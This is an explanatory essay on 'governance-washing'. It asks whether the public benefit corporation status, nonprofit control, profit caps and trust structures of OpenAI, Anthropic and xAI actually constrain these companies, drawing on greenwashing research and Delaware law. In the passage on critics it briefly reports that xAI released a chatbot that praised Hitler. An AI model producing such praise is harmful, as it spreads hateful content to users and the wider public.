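# Governance-washing: are AI companies' mission-bound corporate structures more than reputation?

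## What is governance-washing, and which AI companies are accused of it?

Governance-washing means gaining a reputation for accountability from a corporate structure that does little to constrain the company. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means earning environmental credit without environmental performance. Critics accuse three artificial intelligence (AI) developers of it: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each adopted a mission-bound structure, a legal arrangement meant to make a company serve a stated public purpose as well as its investors, or ahead of them. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, the management scholar Christopher Marquis (2025) called the industry's use of one such arrangement, the public benefit corporation, "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". Marquis argues that it gives the companies a "veneer of accountability"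 with regulators and the public, which spares them closer oversight of their daily operations.

The dispute has become more pressing since Marquis wrote. Anthropic had built its reputation on the promise that developing safe AI matters more than winning the commercial race, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, so investors who never made that promise now own part of it.

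### The corporate forms

A company's shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. The charter, the company's founding legal document, sets out what kinds of shares exist, which votes they carry and, in some companies, what the company is for. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties and can also vote directors out. Many companies pay directors partly in shares. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its own structure, concludes that every important pressure on directors pushes them towards shareholders' financial interests, whatever the law strictly permits. Each mission-bound structure changes what directors owe, who elects them, or how much investors stand to gain.

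A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profit, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Maryland passed the first law allowing such companies in 2010. By May 2025, 41 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* (2025).

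Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how a PBC differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, because Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. A PBC's board might have had to consider more than the price (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). It could still have sold, because PBC directors may consider more factors but decide for themselves how much each one matters. Critics also find many loopholes in the law that is supposed to police PBCs.

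Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have used the public benefit corporation (PBC) form, and ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* lists a fourth AI start-up, Inflection. xAI incorporated in Nevada, which calls its version a benefit corporation, and its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report. xAI dropped the status in 2024. Few PBCs trade on a stock exchange, and those that did before Anthropic, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, so there is little precedent for a listed PBC of Anthropic's size.

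Nonprofit control changes who elects the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board must pursue its charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power, and set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit to raise the money. By design, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company without owning most of it. It appoints every director and can replace them at any time, but it owns only 26% of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the company reorganised in October 2025, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

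A profit cap limits investors' returns. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower multiples for later investors. TechCrunch reported a worry at the time that the structure was "limited" in name only, since few investments ever return a hundredfold. OpenAI removed the cap in the 2025 reorganisation, and its shareholders now hold ordinary stock.

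Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) also changes who elects directors, but does so by holding a special class of stock with the right to elect and remove some of them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by three lawyers who helped to design the Trust, described a gradual transfer of power in which the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company's success. By the time of the stock-market listing, the board had grown to seven and the Trust had a say over four of the seats, though Ortutay reported that one of the four also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. An override provision also allows others to end the Trust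 without the trustees' consent.

In October 2026, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Google and Meta develop advanced AI with none of these forms. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto had no legal force. Meta's unusual share structure is designed to keep votes in the hands of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and is not tied to a public mission. Anthropic also concentrates votes in its founders' hands. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on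 general matters, alongside the separate share held by the Trust.

| Developer | Form | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | Founded 2015 |
| OpenAI | For-profit arm under nonprofit control | Since 2019 |
| OpenAI | Profit cap | 2019 to 2025 |
| OpenAI | PBC (Delaware) | Since October 2025 |
| Anthropic | PBC (Delaware) | Since 2021 |
| Anthropic | Trust that elects directors | Since 2023 |
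| xAI | Benefit corporation (Nevada) | 2023 to 2024 |
| Google, Meta | None | |

### Three claims inside one charge

Anyone who accuses a company of governance-washing is claiming that people trust the company more because of its structure, that the structure rarely stops those in control from doing what they would otherwise do, and that the people who built it knew this or wanted it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A structure might win a company trust and deserve it, which is not governance-washing. A structure might be weak and little known, so that the company is badly governed but has misled no one. Or founders might believe in their structure and use it to raise money and hire idealistic staff, but find that it fails the first time the mission costs the company money, in which case the public's trust was misplaced although nobody lied.

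The weak version of the charge, which covers that last case, is that companies gain trust their structures do not justify, whatever their motives. The strong version adds that the people who created the structures knew or intended this. The two versions require different evidence. Charters, statutes and the record of past conflicts can show how far a structure binds a company, but evidence of motive has to come from what founders wrote and said among themselves, or from conduct that is hard to explain any other way. The remedies may differ too, because a better statute might fix a structure that is merely weak, but a company that never wanted to be bound will look for another gap in the rules.

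Critics tend to assume without much scrutiny that these structures earn trust. Marquis gives no example of a regulator who held back because a company was a PBC. In the same article, Marquis attributes the lack of federal oversight to the Trump administration's pro-growth AI plan, which would presumably have favoured OpenAI whatever its legal form. These structures plausibly help with recruits, customers and legislators, but how much they help is mostly guesswork.

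### Who alleges pretence, and who alleges weakness

*Big Tech's Big Lie*, by De Brún and Satija, describes technology companies' claims to social good, including PBC registration, as "a mirage of altruism" meant to avoid regulation and grab power, and it names Anthropic.

Marquis is harder to classify. Marquis uses the language of pretence, accusing companies of "virtue-signaling" and saying the PBC must become more than "a reputational shield", but the evidence is mainly about the form's weakness. The main example is xAI, which built a polluting supercomputer near a predominantly Black neighbourhood in Memphis and released a chatbot that praised Hitler. But xAI had already given up its benefit-corporation status by the time of the Hitler episode in 2025, so that episode is weaker evidence of what the form allows than Marquis supposed. Marquis also calls PBCs "a promising tool" and wants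 states to require measurable goals, published annual reports and independent audits, which suggests that Marquis does not consider the form worthless.

The related phrase "impact washing" comes from social enterprise. In November 2024 Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* put the question to a range of experts. OpenAI was then planning to free its business from nonprofit control and turn it into a PBC. Melanie Rieback, who co-founded a not-for-profit security consultancy, argued that Delaware's 2020 changes to its PBC law, which narrowed who can sue, probably make it easier for chief executives to entrench themselves. She warned that if OpenAI could leave its mission behind and keep the credit, other companies would copy it. Rhodri Davies, who runs a think tank on philanthropy, said it would look bad if OpenAI were adopting a "convenient mantle"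 to do what it wanted anyway. Only the technology ethicist James Gauci came close to alleging pretence from the start, comparing OpenAI's old ideals to a lighthouse that "may have never existed".

Luke Fletcher, a lawyer quoted in the article, disagreed. He thought it "misguided" to see the PBC as a shelter for management, and read the Delaware changes as clarifying that PBC directors face no more legal risk than other directors. But he also said that "the powers in the land can rewrite even the most hardwired mission-locked constitution". The plan that the people quoted were judging did not go through in that form. The nonprofit kept control in 2025, so their warnings only partly apply to OpenAI today.

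Writers on AI safety use the term "safety-washing" for the worry that AI companies could come to use badges of responsible development the way polluters have used green labels. Their complaints about particular structures are often more technical than the term suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticized the design of Anthropic's Trust without accusing anyone of faking it, concluding from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help and that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

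Much of the academic criticism would apply even to companies that are sincere about their missions. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes what it calls the standard critique of mission guardians, the people whom a company empowers to put its mission ahead of its investors' wishes. According to this critique, a firm can reward directors for profit because profit is measurable, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting society, so they will give in when the company needs to raise money. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at OpenAI and Anthropic, the gradual slide of a mission-bound company towards ordinary profit-seeking. It suggests that the pressure may come less from traditional shareholders than from other groups in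 the American technology world. Jones (2026), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, doubts that mission-bound structures can work, on the grounds that people who must choose between altruism and profit will usually choose profit.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Because they believe this, Kreps said, they may not ask how public benefit should be measured.

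Some of OpenAI's sharpest opponents have likewise shifted from questioning its motives to judging its performance. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought the company's restructuring plans, acknowledges that the final deal left the Foundation with real powers, including the power to halt the release of a model. It then lists five signs that would show, over the following year, whether OpenAI is using the new structure seriously. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, also judged the outcome better than earlier proposals. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

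### The defenders' reply

Defenders mostly grant that the structures are imperfect but deny that they are a sham. Directors of an ordinary company who give up profit for the public's sake risk a lawsuit, or at least a dispute about their duties, while directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are permitted to make that choice. Anthropic calls this "legal latitude" and gives the example of a board deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. In the same 2023 account, the company conceded that permission was not enough, because the PBC form does not make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to care about it. Anthropic said it added the Trust for this reason, and Morley and colleagues present the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". OpenAI's chairman, in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), claims that OpenAI has "the strongest representation of mission-focused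 governance in the industry today". Defenders argue that these companies should be compared with Google and Meta, which have made no similar commitments, and that even an imperfect structure constrains a company.

This is a good answer to the claim that the corporate forms do nothing, but a weaker one to the charge that they earn more trust than they justify, because a structure can constrain a company a little while greatly improving its reputation. Permission to forgo profit helps only directors who already want to use it. Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors, and whether those people can keep that power when a decision becomes expensive.

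## How well does the comparison with greenwashing and ethics-washing hold?

Too few AI companies have mission-bound structures for a statistical study of whether those structures hold when a decision becomes expensive. But researchers have studied greenwashing for decades. They have also studied a lesser-known practice, closer to what AI companies are accused of, in which a company announces a limit on its own executives and then never applies it.

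### Greenwashing

Most accounts trace the word "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay by the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. Westerveld suspected that the hotels mostly wanted to save money on laundry, since they made little effort to cut waste elsewhere.

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. One of its examples is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean-air rules. By this definition, neither a polluter that keeps quiet nor a clean company that boasts is greenwashing. A company can become a greenwasher by starting to boast about a bad record, or by repeating claims that were once true while its record gets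 worse. The second route requires no dishonest founder and resembles the amoral drift that critics see in AI companies.

Delmas and Burbano mainly blamed weak regulation for greenwashing. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, brought 37 cases over environmental claims between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five.

Because many misleading claims are literally true, *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes the good news about its record and withholds the bad. Its example is a voluntary US government scheme that let electric utilities report their greenhouse gas emissions project by project, so they could report only the projects that had gone well. Between 1995 and 2003, utilities in the scheme reported reductions even though their emissions rose, while utilities outside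 it cut theirs.

Lyon and Maxwell built an economic model of when greenwashing is profitable. A company has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. The manager may or may not learn the results before everyone else. The manager can publish or withhold a known result but cannot lie about it, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes. Investors then price the shares, knowing that managers like to hide failures.

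Suppose that a success is worth $10 million and a failure nothing, that the two are equally likely, and that the manager has an even chance of learning each result early. If a manager who knows of one success and one failure publishes both, the company is worth $10 million. If the manager publishes only the success, investors cannot tell whether the missing result is bad or just not known yet, so they allow for both possibilities and value the company at about $13.3 million. The extra $3.3 million is the reward for greenwashing, and the company gets it even though investors know that companies withhold failures.

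The model then adds an activist who investigates companies that publish a success without giving a full account, and punishes those caught hiding a failure. The expected penalty is the chance that the activist catches and punishes the company, multiplied by what the punishment costs the company. In the example above, the manager publishes both results once the expected penalty exceeds $5 million. At $10 million, the difference between a success and a failure, no company greenwashes.

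Some companies respond to the threat by saying less. A company that investors expect to do badly will publish everything, because investors already assume the worst about whatever it withholds. A company with a good reputation may publish nothing, since a boast would gain it little and could bring an investigation. There is also some evidence outside the model that scrutiny matters. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), a summary in Work in Progress of an international study of selective disclosure, reports that scrutiny from civil society was a key factor in how much companies greenwash.

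The model fits corporate governance rather well. A company could publicize its trustees' power to elect directors but keep quiet about an override provision that lets others end the trust, giving a false impression through true statements. It would have less excuse than a polluter, because a company always knows the terms of its own trust. In the model, managers benefit from greenwashing only if investors doubt whether they know the bad news. As that doubt disappears, the model predicts full disclosure, because investors treat silence as an admission. Outsiders would therefore be right to suspect that a clause the company withholds is unfavourable, unless it has another good reason for secrecy.

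Critics should also consider that if they go after only the AI companies that make commitments, others may conclude that it is safer to make none. Lyon and Maxwell point out that activists denounced BP, which talked a great deal about its efforts against global warming, while Exxon, a vocal climate change sceptic, attracted less attention.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean adopting a formal policy or structure while leaving everyday practice unchanged. Meyer and Rowan developed the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) from research on schools, where official standards appeared to satisfy governments and communities while teaching went on much as before. They argued that organizations gain legitimacy and resources, and become more likely to survive, by adopting the structures society expects of them. When those structures would interfere with the work, organizations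 keep them separate from it.

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested this idea in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), a study of 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. Shareholders at the time were demanding more control over executives, and one popular response was the long-term incentive plan, which rewards executives only if the company meets performance goals over several years. Such a plan has no effect until the board makes grants under it, and the study found that a substantial number of companies adopted plans and then made little or no use of them. This was especially common in companies with powerful chief executives or poor results. Companies that adopted plans early were more likely to make real use of them, while later adopters may have wanted to appear respectable.

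Investors do not seem to have preferred plans that companies used to plans that they never used. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) identified 197 new plans adopted between 1985 and 1991 in a sample of 408 companies. In 102 cases, the company never made a grant. Over two days, starting around when each company mailed the announcement to shareholders, shares in the companies that never used their plans gained 2.13% more than expected, based on the returns of companies of similar risk. Shares in the companies that used their plans gained 1.85% more than expected. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and both groups' gains were still there a year later.

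Share prices rose 2.83% over the two days when a company's announcement described an unused plan as a way to align executives' interests with shareholders', compared with 1.37% when it didn't give that explanation. Unused plans also raised share prices at companies where large professional investors owned a lot of the stock, which suggests that these investors were no harder to impress.

Unused plans also seem to have headed off other reforms. Shareholder groups at the time wanted companies to split the roles of chief executive and board chair. Companies that had adopted an incentive plan in the previous three years and never used it had about 56% lower odds of doing so, based on Westphal and Zajac's estimate. They were also less likely to increase the proportion of outsiders on their boards. This is relevant to Marquis's complaint that PBC status spares AI companies closer oversight, because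 it shows that an empty measure can relieve pressure for a real one, although the pressure here came from shareholders and not from governments.

Share buybacks followed a similar pattern. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which returns spare cash to shareholders and leaves executives with less to spend. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined the buyback programmes of 412 companies between 1985 and 1991 and tracked purchases for five years after each announcement. In an average year, a company bought only 9% of the shares available under its programme.

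The researchers also scored each chief executive's power over the board, partly by how many directors had joined after the chief executive took over. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their programmes, but the effect was small. After allowing for other influences, a one-point rise in the score, or about one standard deviation, reduced yearly purchases by 0.4 percentage points. Companies were also more likely to neglect a programme if they shared directors with other companies that had neglected theirs, which suggests that boards learn from each other that an announcement commits them to little.

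A company that doesn't complete an announced stock buyback hasn't necessarily broken a promise. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) describes a theory that the announcement itself can draw investors' attention to underpriced shares, leaving some companies with less need to buy. But a study of more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, reported by the Illinois News Bureau, found that companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through.

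Disclosure rules may help. In 2004 US regulators began requiring companies to report their buybacks every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them.

More recent governance reforms have had the same problem. By 2010, about two-thirds of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares, had guidelines requiring executives to own company stock. *All The Rage* (Van Bekkum and Zhang, 2014) found that companies applied the guidelines very loosely and that executives did not end up owning more stock.

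These studies are the closest empirical precedent for the charge of governance-washing. They show that large companies often adopt limits on their executives without applying them, and that experienced investors reward the companies anyway. But an incentive plan or a buyback needs someone inside the company to carry it out, so executives and directors can defeat it by doing nothing. A trust that already holds voting shares can act without management's permission. Neglect could make the Trust ineffective only if the trustees were passive or management had some way around them.

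### Ethics-washing

In technology policy, the complaint became known as "ethics-washing". Ben Wagner, a technology policy scholar, discussed the term in the 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* and argued that companies and governments were using talk of ethics as an easy alternative to binding law. Wagner still saw a role for ethics, and proposed conditions that would make ethical commitments meaningful, including independent outside oversight and a clear account of what happens when a commitment conflicts with existing law.

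The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. Part of his job was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons that kill and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final text of April 2019 contained "critical concerns" instead of red lines. In a newspaper article that month, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay effective regulation. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, so he evidently thought that a document could be useful and still serve as ethics-washing.

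Google provided the best-known example at almost the same time. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The members included the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment, citing her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

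The episode is weaker evidence of pretence than people sometimes suppose, because Google gave up the council over a row about its membership, before the council had offered any advice that Google might have disliked. But it does show how easily Google could get rid of an advisory body, since the council had no shares, no votes and no legal right to exist.

Members of such bodies can at least resign in public. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board to advise it on police technology. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Their resignations embarrassed Axon, but they had no vote that could stop the plan.

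Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that accusations of ethics-washing can go too far. Bietti agreed that companies misuse the language of ethics, but argued that some critics had begun to treat ethics itself as merely corporate self-regulation or public relations. That view dismisses moral philosophy as a way to work out what companies and governments should do, including what the law should require. Critics of corporate structures can make the same mistake. Someone who concludes from one weak trust that all trusts are for show cannot recognize a strong one and has no reason to ask for one. Companies that exaggerate cause some of this distrust themselves. Burbano, in a Columbia Business School article on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, says that greenwashing by some firms makes consumers less trusting even of firms that are legitimately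 working on their environmental performance.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Outsiders can check a claim about emissions at any time, at least in principle. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. The deception worked for years, until independent researchers measured the exhaust on the road. A mission-bound structure comes with a claim about who would prevail if the mission conflicted with making money, and outsiders may have nothing to measure until that happens. Before Anthropic's listing, Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay).

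If trustees have never overruled management, that record is therefore hard to interpret, and both critics and defenders can cite it. The trustees may be too weak or too friendly to overrule managers, or managers may know what the trustees would reject and not propose it.

Lawyers can partly check a governance structure before a dispute arises by reading the charter or trust agreement and working out who would win. They need the full text, since a single clause can reverse the answer. Even then, they cannot learn from the text whether the people who hold a power would be willing to use it.

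Corporate structures also differ from greenwashing advertisements because they can give people legal power over the company. When Google put the motto "Don't be evil" in its prospectus, its founders also told investors that the company would forgo some short-term gains to do good for the world. Neither statement gave anyone a vote, a board seat or a veto. Google removed the motto from the opening of its code of conduct in 2018 without needing any outsider's agreement. By contrast, Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have legal rights over who sits on the board. Those rights hold whatever the founders privately intended, so a future trustee or foundation director could use them even against the people who wrote them.

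This counts in the defenders' favour, though legal rights are not the only constraint on companies. Google employees quoted "Don't be evil" in a 2018 letter opposing the company's work on a military AI project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The motto was unenforceable, but it helped employees argue their case to a company that needed them.

### What would count as evidence of washing

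Secrecy about a structure's terms is the easiest sign of governance-washing to check. A company that wants people to rely on its structure can publish the charter, the trust agreement and any amendments, including the rules for ending the structure. It may have honest reasons to withhold some details, such as a trustee's privacy, but these rarely apply to a clause about who can overrule whom.

A structure is also suspect if it leaves control with the people it is supposed to constrain. Westphal and Zajac's findings offer some support for this, although the effect they measured for buybacks was modest. Founders have to choose a mission's first guardians because nobody else is there to do it, so that choice proves little. Better evidence comes from who chooses the guardians' successors, who can dismiss them, who pays their advisers and who can change the rules.

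A company may have good reasons to replace a governance structure that works badly or no longer suits its circumstances. Suspicion is fairer if the company drops the structure just as it is about to cost the company money or block a plan, and puts nothing of similar strength in its place. Google's council doesn't meet this test, because it had not yet blocked anything.

The hardest sign to judge is the absence of any decision that outsiders can trace to the structure. In a company's first year, this absence means very little. It means more if profit and the stated mission have visibly conflicted several times and the company chose profit each time. Even then, the guardians may have won arguments in private. They could remove much of this doubt by publishing, perhaps after a delay, how often they objected and what management did next.

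## What can the law make a public benefit corporation do?

Like most large US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Their duties as public benefit corporations (PBCs) come from eight short sections of the Delaware Code, titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. Delaware's ordinary company law governs everything those sections don't cover.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one "specific" public benefit in its charter, but almost any benefit qualifies. It can be any positive effect, or any reduction in harm, for some category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. The statute's examples range from artistic and religious effects to technological ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told companies considering the form to draft their purpose "with appropriate flexibility".

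Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' profit, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but it does not rank them or set a minimum weight for any of them. Two boards could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both obey the law.

The same section gives directors considerable protection. They owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company harms them or because the public benefit was supposed to help them. Someone injured by an AI product might sue the company under other laws, but could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

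Directors meet their duties to shareholders if a balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

Directors who fail even that test are unlikely to owe damages personally. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless a PBC's charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not considered disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest. Owning the company's shares does not usually create a conflict by itself, so a director with a large shareholding can choose profit over the mission and still count as disinterested.

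Section 366 requires the company to send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. No outsider has to check it. A company's charter or bylaws can require more, such as yearly statements, publication or outside certification.

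### Who can sue

Under section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue over the balancing duty. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Take a company worth $1 trillion. If it is private, 2% means a stake of $20 billion, which only its founders and largest backers are likely to hold. If it is listed, $2 million is enough, or 0.0002% of the company. (The $2 million figure becomes the easier test for any listed company worth more than $100 million.)

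Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed many more people to sue. A few employees with valuable shares could now do so, and so could a charity with a modest endowment, though they would generally need to have held stock when the board made the disputed decision. The ownership threshold is a minor obstacle at a very large listed company, but winning is much harder because of the protections in section 365.

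### The 2020 amendments

Delaware created the form in 2013 through *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. At first, a company needed the approval of 90% of every class of its shares to become a PBC. Shareholders who had not voted for the change could also ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them out, a remedy known as appraisal. The legislature removed these barriers in two stages.

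| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Special appraisal rights on becoming a PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of every class | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Unlisted companies only |
| 2020 | Majority | Majority | None |

Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* explains that the 2020 cut to a simple majority applied both to becoming a public benefit corporation and to ceasing to be one. The old threshold for leaving had also applied to changing the stated purpose and to merging into a company that did not share it. A simple majority can now approve these too, unless the company's charter requires more. If a company's founders control the board and more than half the votes, the statute alone would not stop them from dropping the mission.

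The legislature also gave directors more legal protection. Before 2020, a company that didn't want a disinterested failure to balance to count as disloyalty or bad faith had to say so in its charter. That protection now applies automatically unless the charter removes it. The rule about directors who own stock is also new. The ownership threshold for suing was already in the 2013 Act, although Pioneers Post dated it to 2020. It originally covered derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, and the 2020 amendments extended it to every kind of suit over the balancing duty.

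Critics such as Melanie Rieback think these changes shelter chief executives from investors and make the form easier to use for show. Because leaving the form is now easier, a company can also adopt the label while it brings goodwill and drop it once it gets in the way. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming* (2020) is more favourable, calling Delaware "the most friendly jurisdiction" for companies that want to become PBCs.

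Making it easier to become a public benefit corporation can reasonably be defended. In July 2020, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no listed Delaware company that had converted in the previous five years. Veeva Systems, a software company, converted in 2021. Making it easier to give up the status is harder to defend as a help to sincere companies, but they can
 write a two-thirds vote requirement for leaving into their charters.

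Even a two-thirds vote requirement protects a company's mission only if enough shareholders care about the mission. In 2026 the shoe company Allbirds, a listed PBC, decided to sell its footwear business and move into AI computing. It asked shareholders to give up its PBC status because the new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation", according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. The charter vote was 26,898,660 in favour and 28,038 against, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026).

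### Vague purposes and missing reports

Marquis objects to Delaware's law mainly because it lets companies choose vague purposes and keep their reports private, and lets only shareholders go to court.

Marquis points to OpenAI's aim of benefiting "all of humanity" and argues that such language could justify almost any course of action. Nothing in section 362 prevents a purpose this vague. But Marquis goes slightly too far in claiming that Delaware does not require measurable standards. Section 366 requires the board to adopt standards and report facts against them, although the board picks the standards and can pick easy ones. Pioneers Post reported a similar complaint from Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, the nonprofit that campaigned for benefit corporation laws. He noted that a PBC reports on its social impact once every two years using its own measurements, while most mainstream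 companies have to produce audited accounts every year.

Marquis is right that the statement can stay private. This probably matters less at a listed company, because anyone can buy a share and a document sent to thousands of shareholders is unlikely to stay secret. At a private company, investors and employees with stock may be the only people who see it.

A more basic problem is that many companies may not write a report at all. Most states follow a model law that is stricter than Delaware's. It requires companies to publish a yearly report on their websites, including an assessment against a standard developed by an outside body. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for these reports in July 2014 on the websites of 123 benefit corporations that had formed by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii. Where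 a company had no website, Murray tried to contact its representatives.

Murray had expected between 30% and 60% of the companies to comply. Of the 100 that were still active, eight had a report. Among the 24 without a website, 22 did not reply and two admitted that they had not produced a report. One company's representative said it was still "in pilot mode without revenue", though the law has no exception for that. Some of the companies that did not reply may have been close to shutting down, but leaving out all 22 raises the compliance rate only from 8% to about 10%.

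These were young companies in the first years of a new legal form, so the figure is weak evidence about a business with Anthropic's lawyers and money. Still, the problem seems to have lasted. *A Strong First Step* (Dorff 2026), a generally sympathetic account by a law professor who wrote a book on PBCs, reports that most companies are not complying with the reporting duty and most states are not enforcing it. Murray's count would be hard to repeat in Delaware, because a company there can meet its reporting duty without publishing anything.

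### The first lawsuit

Marquis calls the shareholders' right to sue "a hollow remedy" because the harms from AI fall mostly on people who own no shares. The statute supports this view. State attorneys general did attach conditions to OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, but they have that power over charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI.

For more than a decade, no Delaware court ruled on the duties of PBC directors. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and that ran short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds, which had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its shares, offered urgent financing in return for the right to convert their loans into stock, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%.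 The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's previous funding round, in 2021.

A committee of three independent directors hired advisers to look for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less. Shareholders who together owned more than half of MPower wrote to object and asked for a vote. The company never held one, and the committee approved the financing. A group with nearly 30% of the stock then sued.

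Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available, a duty known as the Revlon doctrine after a 1986 case. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than an everyday business decision. He dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not alleged facts that would overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

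The shareholders sued over money, complaining that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. They did not challenge its balancing as a whole, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. There appears to be no reported case of shareholders suing because a PBC's directors neglected its public benefit.

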